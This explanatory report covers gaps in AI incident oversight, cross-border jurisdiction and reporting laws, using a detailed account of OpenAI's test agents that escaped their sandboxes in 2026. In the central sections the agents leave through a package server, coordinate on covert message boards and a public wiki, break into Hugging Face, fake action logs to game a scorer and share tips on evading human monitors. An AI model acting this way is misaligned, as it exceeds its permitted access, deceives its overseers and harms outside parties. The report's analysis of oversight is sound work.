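# Who is in charge when an AI system causes harm across borders, agencies and cloud providers

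## What does it mean for no one to own part of AI oversight?

AI oversight means preventing AI systems from doing harm and dealing with the harm that still occurs. Many bodies share this work. The companies that build AI models test them and watch for misuse. Several governments have set up institutes to study the most advanced models. Older authorities, such as banking supervisors and police forces, use their existing powers when an AI system causes trouble in their field. An AI incident is, roughly, an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does. Definitions differ over whether near misses, deliberate misuse and slow social effects count, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026), a non-profit's record of a meeting of 36 experts in London.

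AI systems can easily move beyond the authority of each of these bodies. A developer in one country can run a model on computers it rents in several others, and the model can act over the internet on machines almost anywhere. A public authority's powers usually stop at a border and are often limited to one subject. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government can ask today who would detect the model, which agency would own the problem, whom that agency would have to consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. It doesn't need to predict whether or when this will happen. Sometimes it will find that nobody is assigned to detect the model, or that no agency owns the problem.

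### Three kinds of gap

An unowned gap, or seam, is a task in preventing or answering an AI incident that no body has both the duty and the power to perform. A body with only the duty can ask for cooperation but can't compel it, while a body with only the power can decline to act. If a body has both and does the job badly, that is an ordinary failure, and better staff or closer supervision may fix it. Even good staff can't close a gap unless someone changes who is responsible for what.

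Gaps come in three kinds. The simplest is a missing power, where no body has the legal means to do what the situation requires. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis, according to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon (Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*). A power can also be missing when the law already imposes a duty on companies. Laws that make companies disclose their safety practices depend on a regulator that can understand the disclosures and has the authority to act on them, but The Future Society reports that regulators rarely have both in practice.

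A duty is missing when someone has the power to act but doesn't have to use it. A cloud company can usually suspend a customer who breaks its terms, but it may have no obligation to do so. An American prosecutor can choose whether to open a case. Reporting laws can have the same weakness. The Future Society points out that neither the European Union's AI Act nor California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, settles whether a company's disclosure should trigger automatic consequences or only add to the evidence on file. If it only adds to the file, an official can meet the law's requirements by reading an alarming report and storing it. These gaps are easy to overlook because an organisation chart shows an authority in the right place.

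The last kind is the lack of a lead authority, a body named in advance to direct the response and settle who does what. Several bodies hold partial powers, but none directs the others. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during internal cybersecurity tests. The White House monitored events (Revell (2026), *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*) and 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan (2026), *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*), but neither step amounts to running a response. Without a lead authority, conflicting instructions are as much a danger as delay. Police may want a server left untouched as evidence while a cyber agency wants it wiped within the hour, and both may be right under their own rules.

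### The six functions

A gap may exist in some functions of incident response but not others. The six functions are receiving the warning, declaring an emergency, ordering a stop, coordinating the response, investigating, and securing compensation.

Somebody has to receive the warning, understand it and know whom to call next. Reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union address this function, but The Future Society objects that "reporting is not response", since no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

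Declaring an emergency means deciding that ordinary procedures are no longer enough. That decision requires an escalation threshold, an agreed test for passing an incident to a higher or international level. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response to loss of control, meaning that the people responsible for an AI system cannot reliably direct or stop it.

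Ordering a stop is the most intrusive of the six. It can mean isolating machines, halting further training of a model or disabling the applications built on it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for clearly defined authority to take such steps. The stop also has to last until the threat is removed. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting containment earlier means starting over, since a hostile system might have left dormant copies on other devices. Whoever gives the order therefore needs a say in when it ends.

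Coordinating the response means passing information between the parties, deciding what happens first, and resolving conflicting instructions. Investigating means finding out what went wrong, and it depends on access to records and to the model itself. According to The Future Society, investigators frequently cannot determine which system was involved, how someone had modified it or where else it might be running. Securing compensation is the function that matters most to the people harmed. Most legal systems require a claimant to prove that a particular party was negligent, which is very hard when the harm resulted from several companies' decisions and no single decision was careless.

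Few bodies hold all six, largely because legislatures created most of them for other problems. A banking supervisor, for example, can demand a bank's records but has no say over a hospital's. Information is scattered too. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies a set of escalation criteria to ten incidents, some real and some constructed, and describes cases in which no single actor can see both what led to the harm and the harm itself. A developer may notice that someone has stolen a model but never learn what the thief did with it.

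Some separation between oversight bodies is deliberate and sensible. The international rules for civil aviation, which Gomez and colleagues cite as a precedent, require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. Pilots would probably tell less to an investigator who also issued fines. So the existence of several bodies doesn't by itself show that there is a gap in oversight.

Still, a partial set of functions may be much less useful than it looks. Mengesha and colleagues rated 13 of 65 listed government capabilities against a collection of invented crises. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no realistic substitute, so they suggest that a government with only some of the capabilities may in effect have none. The number deserves little weight because the small research team did the rating itself, assessed each capability at most twice and describes the results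 as preliminary. Their reasoning is easier to accept, since a warning can't prevent harm if it reaches an office with no power to act and no duty to pass it on.

### Who the actors are

AI developers train the models and often run them. They tend to know most about how a model behaves, and they can switch off the copies they control. Their published safety policies concentrate on prevention and neglect coordination once prevention fails. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) attributes this neglect to costs that fall on a few parties while the benefits spread widely.

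AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models, usually without power to give orders. Examples are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom. According to a British government answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the UK institute addresses loss of control through research, studying whether models could evade human control and funding work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, recommends giving such institutes formal crisis roles in advance.

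Cyber agencies, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), protect networks and help respond to attacks. CISA's British counterpart, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), leads the country's defence against cyber threats and classed 204 of 429 incidents in its 2025 review as nationally significant, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. These agencies have incident-response experience that AI institutes lack, though mostly against human attackers.

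Sector regulators supervise one industry, such as banking, health care or energy. Their rules can be precise, but they apply only to that industry. For example, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act covers computer failures in finance but not in hospitals. According to Gomez and colleagues, its thresholds include effects on more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients, a duration of more than 24 hours and an impact on two or more member states.

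General law enforcers are the police, prosecutors, consumer protection agencies and, in the United States, state attorneys general. They can act against almost any company, typically after the damage is done. It is unclear how well the laws they enforce apply to AI. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that American law may offer no clear answer when an AI agent carries out a hack.

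Compute providers rent out the computers on which developers train or run AI models. They can shut those computers down, but they may know little about what a customer's software is doing. International organisations bring governments together but seldom give orders. Chatham House proposes that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities, extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and that the UN's digital technology office write protocols for cross-border incidents. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that no international body is designated to coordinate responses to AI incidents.

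### The test scenario

The test scenario, an invented incident, involves all of these actors. A Californian developer rents servers in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore from two American cloud companies and uses them to run an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The agent uses stolen credentials and disrupts payments at a German bank and appointments at British hospitals. The developer tries to shut the agent down but cannot stop every copy at once.

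Nobody involved would see the whole incident. Bank staff see payments failing. Hospital administrators see a broken booking system and have no reason to connect it to Frankfurt. The cloud companies see a customer using servers it has paid for.

Even once officials had the facts, they could disagree about whether the event counted as "loss of control". The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Gruetzemacher quotes it, reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The test scenario might fall short of that. It fits better under the definition that Somani and colleagues use, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour,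 distinguishes three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm below the level of a national event, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. The test scenario would start as a deviation and could become bounded if the payments stayed down long enough. If a response plan began only when "loss of control" occurred, governments using different definitions would start it at different times.

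### Whose law applies

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, things and events. It has two parts, and when an AI system causes harm across borders, a state may have one without the other. Prescriptive jurisdiction is the power to make binding rules, which can extend to conduct abroad. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to compel obedience through police, courts and prosecutors, and it normally ends at the border. *Jurisdiction in Cyberspace* (van Benthem, Kulesza and colleagues, 2024), a paper by European and Chinese lawyers, traces this limit to the *Lotus* case of 1927. The international court of the time held that a state may not exercise its power in another state's territory unless some rule permits it.

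A state needs a link to events abroad before it can apply its rules to them. The most common link is territory. A state may claim jurisdiction over an act that began on its soil, or one that began elsewhere and was completed there. Cloud computing makes it harder to say where an act began, because a provider can split one job across servers in several countries, and van Benthem and colleagues see growing emphasis on where the results appear. Some states also claim jurisdiction over conduct that affects them even though no element of the offence took place on their territory. This basis is well established in competition law but disputed in other areas of law, because almost anything online can affect almost anything else.

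A state may also regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, and nationality is a less controversial basis for jurisdiction. States claim jurisdiction, too, over some acts that injure their nationals or threaten vital interests such as national security. The test scenario involves all of these grounds.

| Ground | Fact in the test scenario | States with a possible claim |
|---|---|---|
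| The act took place there | Servers in Virginia, Ireland and Singapore ran the agent | United States, Ireland, Singapore |
| The effects fell there | Payments and hospital appointments failed | Germany, United Kingdom |
| The company is based there | The developer and both cloud companies are American | United States |
| The victims are its nationals | A German bank, British patients | Germany, United Kingdom |
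| The act threatened its vital interests | Payments and health care, if the disruption was grave enough | Germany, United Kingdom |

Such an overlap is not unusual, because national laws often claim jurisdiction on several grounds at once. *Sovereignty and jurisdiction*, a teaching module from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), gives the example of Tanzania's Cybercrimes Act of 2015, which covers offences committed even partly in the country, offences by Tanzanian nationals, and offences by anyone who uses or targets a computer there.

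No rule of customary international law, the unwritten law that grows out of state practice, decides between competing claims to jurisdiction. van Benthem and colleagues find a difficulty with each possible remedy. States could hold back out of respect for one another, but each would be judging its own case. They could rank the grounds for jurisdiction, but a ranking that favoured the place of the act might overlook the country that suffered most. They could negotiate a treaty, but would still have to agree on who goes first.

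German law may well apply to the developer, but establishing that would settle little on the night of the incident, because German officers cannot enter a data centre in Singapore without Singapore's consent. Some states get around this limit by ordering companies within their jurisdiction to hand over data held elsewhere. Van Benthem and colleagues think it may be too early to say that this practice is changing customary law, and halting running software is a much greater demand than handing over copies of files.

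### What the scenario leaves open

- Whom must the developer tell first, and do the bank, the hospitals and the cloud companies each owe somebody a report of their own?
- Who would put those reports side by side and notice that they have one cause?
- Who may declare an emergency, and would the declaration bind anyone outside that country?
- Who can order the developer to stop the agent? If the developer is willing but unable, who can order the cloud companies to do it, and does the order reach Ireland and Singapore?
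- Who leads if American, German, British, Irish and Singaporean authorities want different things?
- Who can inspect the model and its records afterwards, and must they share what they find?
- Who pays the bank's customers and the patients, and which country's courts decide?

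## Who noticed and who acted when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face?

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. Between 10 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and cut it off without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own. The two companies did nearly all the detecting and stopping. They also wrote most of the record, so what outsiders know about OpenAI's decisions comes mainly from OpenAI.

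The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without open internet access, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could still install software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI hosted internally. Artifactory could reach the internet, and it became the agents' main way out of the sandboxes.

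### Warnings inside OpenAI, May to July

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes incidents during training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart could exchange messages. By 26 May, some of them had reached the internet through Artifactory. That day, agents in an unrelated run built a relay on Hugging Face's platform, using login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that relay with the July intrusion.

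An internal OpenAI team saw part of this at the time. It observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report. OpenAI doesn't identify the team in either document or explain whom it told.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. This was probably the best chance to prevent the intrusion, because the staff had identified the test and the route. They apparently hadn't discovered that agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before.

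Late on 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked Artifactory offline. On 5 July responders found the administrator-level compromise, took the service down and revoked the agents' credentials. They told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July. Rebuilding Artifactory happened to wipe the message board. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

By then two groups inside the company had seen the message board, but OpenAI says this board was not apparent to the leaders responsible for the 5 July response. They repaired the software and restarted agents that were inclined to look for another vulnerability in it. OpenAI concedes that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident. It has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it, which suggests that it had not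 settled these questions before.

### The intrusion

Agents regained internet access on 8 July and built a new message board the same day. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation non-profit METR with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

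On 9 July agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, was running without a login requirement, and used it as their base outside OpenAI. The next day an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others. On 11 July agents uploaded datasets built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal their secrets, and later others to make the servers run the agents' commands. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one server process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They eventually ran code on 41 of the processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

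Hugging Face lost less than that access would have allowed. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), reproduces part of the company's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym.

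Hugging Face, the victim, noticed first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Several signals together revealed the compromise. The agents had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed it down. The company closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The agents lost access on 13 July.

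Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests. The safeguards could not tell a defender studying an attack apart from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download and run on their own machines. Few hospitals or local banks could have done the same at short notice.

### How the companies made the connection

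Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, but did not say which agencies or in which country. The company did not know which model had powered the attack, so its report named no suspect.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's agents were still running at the time, and between 13 and 19 July they attacked the company's own research systems and gained administrator control of a group of machines there. A monitoring alert on 19 July led responders to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later.

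On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. It asked Hugging Face to revoke them and learned that Hugging Face already had. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) takes this last detail from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found that name, so it is hard to know whether Hugging Face would soon have identified the source by itself.

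| Date in July | Who told whom | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | OpenAI told JFrog | A flaw in Artifactory |
| By 16 | Hugging Face told law enforcement, then the public | An intrusion by an unidentified AI agent system |
| 17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face | Possible effects on OpenAI's data |
| 20 | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings | Stolen credentials and a probable common cause |
| 21 | OpenAI told the public | Its models' responsibility |
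| By 28 | OpenAI was notifying owners of other services | Accounts that its agents had used |

For a week, Hugging Face could see the harm while OpenAI had records showing what caused it. The published accounts describe no outside body comparing what the two companies knew. The companies made the connection because OpenAI's responders found the credentials and sent a routine request to the right company.

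### A shutdown without a public authority

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its models' role on 21 July and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that this was five days after Hugging Face's announcement. The first statement left out what data the agents had accessed, how long they had access and which software they had exploited.

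OpenAI took nine days to stop everything, longer than the announcement implied. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research sandboxes off from outside networks. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal models and locked away the weights, the files that make up a trained model. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it shut down one more little-used version that staff had since found. OpenAI was searching its own research systems, while the developer in the test scenario would also have to search rented servers abroad.

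OpenAI's list of those involved in the response includes its executives, outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and JFrog. Neither OpenAI's technical report nor Hugging Face's disclosure mentions a public body giving an order or coordinating the response before the agents stopped. The only official contact they mention is Hugging Face's report to law enforcement, and neither company describes what came of it. An agency may have acted in private, but it would have needed to know whose agents they were to order the developer to stop them, and neither company had put that information together until 20 July.

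Leaving the response to the companies worked tolerably well here. Hugging Face contained the damage, OpenAI helped once it understood what had happened, and the two companies investigated together. Hugging Face's chief executive said publicly that he saw no malicious intent. But this outcome depended on a victim with unusual expertise in AI and a developer that chose to come forward.

### Whose systems, and where

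The agents compromised OpenAI's research systems and parts of Hugging Face's. JFrog was involved because it makes Artifactory, but the agents attacked the copy OpenAI hosted, not JFrog's cloud service. JFrog's release notes later credited OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities, according to Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. Modal said its platform remained secure because the agents had taken over only a customer's application. The agents also stored files and stolen credentials on another service, which OpenAI's report identifies only as "Organization 1".

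In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident, plus a few in other tests. The agents had also passed data through public screenshot services, text-sharing sites and similar tools without breaking into them.

The agents took credentials from Hugging Face servers in four public cloud regions. OpenAI doesn't name the regions, so outsiders can't work out which states had a territorial claim to jurisdiction. On the political side, Schneier thinks the break-in would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company.

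### The German wiki

OpenAI agents had meanwhile been using a public website as another message board. DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, lets anyone edit its pages and had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The agents first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak (2026), which cites the researchers' findings. They shared test answers and ways to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Reports of how much they posted range from more than 15,000 edits to 18,000 messages under 3,700 self-given names, the count in Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026).

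The site's moderator began deleting the pages in June, and the agents made backups. Nobody publicly traced the activity to OpenAI until late August, when a group including Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale came across it while searching the internet for unauthorised agents. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial but strong. About half of them had chosen names suggesting a link to the company, and much of the traffic came from Microsoft cloud servers of a kind OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day.

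The date when OpenAI learned that its agents were using a German wiki is still in dispute. Two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face breach. The researchers suspect that some employees knew earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI appeared on the site. The researchers infer that staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. In its statement confirming the episode, OpenAI did not say when it had found out. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

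At least one public body, the European Commission, heard about the wiki. It confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when the report arrived. It is debatable whether the EU's reporting rules cover an agent-filled wiki. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face breach he and a colleague had asked OpenAI about similar cases and that it had refused to answer.

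Investigators soon found traces of AI agents on more sites. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents, seemingly built by OpenAI, posting messages and sharing data without permission. The sites include a chemistry wiki set up by a Massachusetts schoolteacher and the personal pages of two Polish technology workers, according to Reuters. The owners of such sites have no security team to notice an intruding agent, and they might reasonably mistake its activity for ordinary spam.

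### What the agents were looking for

The published accounts agree that the agents in the July 2026 incident were trying to pass their test, but differ on what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation in its first disclosure. METR and Redwood Research had access to the agents' written reasoning and concluded that most of the agents wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

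Their version explains more of the behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, some of which may be impossible, and those 198 account for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag, so they broke into Hugging Face to look for records of other test runs that might help them get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it.

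Nothing in these reports suggests that the agents chose targets because regulatory oversight there was weak. They went to Hugging Face because it seemed likely to hold test material, and to the application on Modal because it was running a related test. They entered other accounts where someone had left a password exposed, which is a weakness in security rather than in regulation. Neither OpenAI's reports nor METR's main findings describe an agent considering which country's police might respond. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

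The agents tried to avoid being caught cheating. At least 20 per cent of the agents whose transcripts METR examined showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not a human. On the wiki, however, agents exchanged advice on hiding from human monitors. The evidence doesn't show whether they were drawn to the wiki because it was nearly abandoned, which made it a good place to go unnoticed, or because anyone could edit it.

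Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and carried on, while a few others refused to take part.

### Who examined OpenAI's account

OpenAI is known to have given its agents' raw transcripts to only three outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigators to answer: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

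OpenAI also set the period the investigators examined, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the first signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the company's own inquiry or its planned remedies. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue and the restart on 7 July fell within the period, but the investigators' questions covered only the agents' conduct, not the staff's, so the only public account of those two decisions is OpenAI's own.

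OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. It paid METR no fee but gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. The terms drew criticism from David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who told Nolan that groups such as METR depend on the companies they investigate for continued access. METR acknowledges in its report that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but the investigators stand by their conclusions.

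The investigators needed those models because the transcripts were too long for three people to read. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI did invite them back twice and supply much more data when they pointed out gaps. The figures for agents and messages are therefore fairly reliable, but the details of the agents' motives are less certain.

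## Which governments does a company have to tell after an AI incident?

OpenAI probably had no duty under AI-specific law to tell any government about the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers to report AI incidents, but only two of the five duties in those laws were in force that month. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) says the incident did not meet the threshold in the state's law. A policy analyst has argued that the European duty did not cover it either. That argument is mostly convincing, but it covers only one of the two models involved.

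An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government bodies anyway, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If no AI law applied, OpenAI could decide when to contact them and how much to disclose.

### The five duties

Each duty is a test with four parts: what counts as an incident, who must report it, to which authority, and how soon.

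| Law | What counts | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In force in July 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | Cal OES | 15 days after discovery | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that one occurred | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
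| Illinois, SB 315 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours after having reason to believe that one occurred | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | Yes, since August 2025 |
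| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities | Usually 15 days, sooner for deaths and critical infrastructure | No |

The state laws apply to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer does not have to be American. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

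California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, but their reporting periods don't all begin at the same point. A developer in California has 15 days from discovering the incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour period can begin as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company can't wait for its own investigation to finish. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same reasonable-belief test.

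The states also share a faster rule for emergencies. If a developer learns that a critical safety incident could very soon kill or badly hurt someone, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The three laws name a recipient for less urgent reports but not for this one, which can go to any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The developer therefore has to work out whom to call during the emergency.

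Ordinary reports can be very short. They give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether the company was using the model internally, according to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Cal OES must review reports from developers and may forward them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't list foreign governments or victims among the possible recipients.

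Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The computing threshold is a tenth of the American one. Providers report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers events that lead directly or indirectly to any of these harms:

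- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The deadlines come from the EU's code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily and OpenAI has signed. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists them: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A signatory would have to report far more to the EU than to California. Even the first report has to describe the harm, the chain of events, the model, the evidence and the company's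 response, as far as the company knows them. The final report adds a root-cause analysis and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses.

Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it partly as an early warning system that lets market surveillance authorities spot harmful patterns. Article 73 could not have applied to the July 2026 incident, because it was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that the first major amendment to the Act came into force at about that time. The amendment postponed the high-risk rules, most of them to December 2027. Article 73 probably has little to apply to before then, because the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk.

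### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan asked whether Cal OES had received any reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said it was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information, but that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold". CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026) has the transcript. To qualify under the law, an incident has to fit only one of four categories.

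| Category in SB 53 | The July 2026 incident |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, results in death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage | An autonomous cyberattack, but with harm far below this level |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no reported injury |
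| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

Snow was clearly right about the first three. The fourth requires no harm, and neither Snow nor Bauer-Kahan mentioned it in their exchange. Bauer-Kahan summarized the threshold as injury or death to 50 people or a billion dollars in damage. The background paper for the hearing, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also lists only death, injury and damage.

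Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the fourth category in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found every part of it uncertain. They noted that public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that some agents had faked records of their actions, so deception is easier to establish now than when Snow testified. But the agents apparently meant to fool an automatic scorer, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether a scorer is part of a developer's "controls or monitoring".

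The law's exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but ExploitGym tests hacking ability, so deception that arose unexpectedly during the test could still count.

Arnold and Llerena think the last requirement, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk a little, and a break-in with limited financial harm falls far short of 50 casualties. One could reply that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. But someone would still have to show that the episode revealed a greater danger of harm on the scale the law describes. Snow's conclusion is reasonable, but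 the question was less clear-cut than the hearing made it seem.

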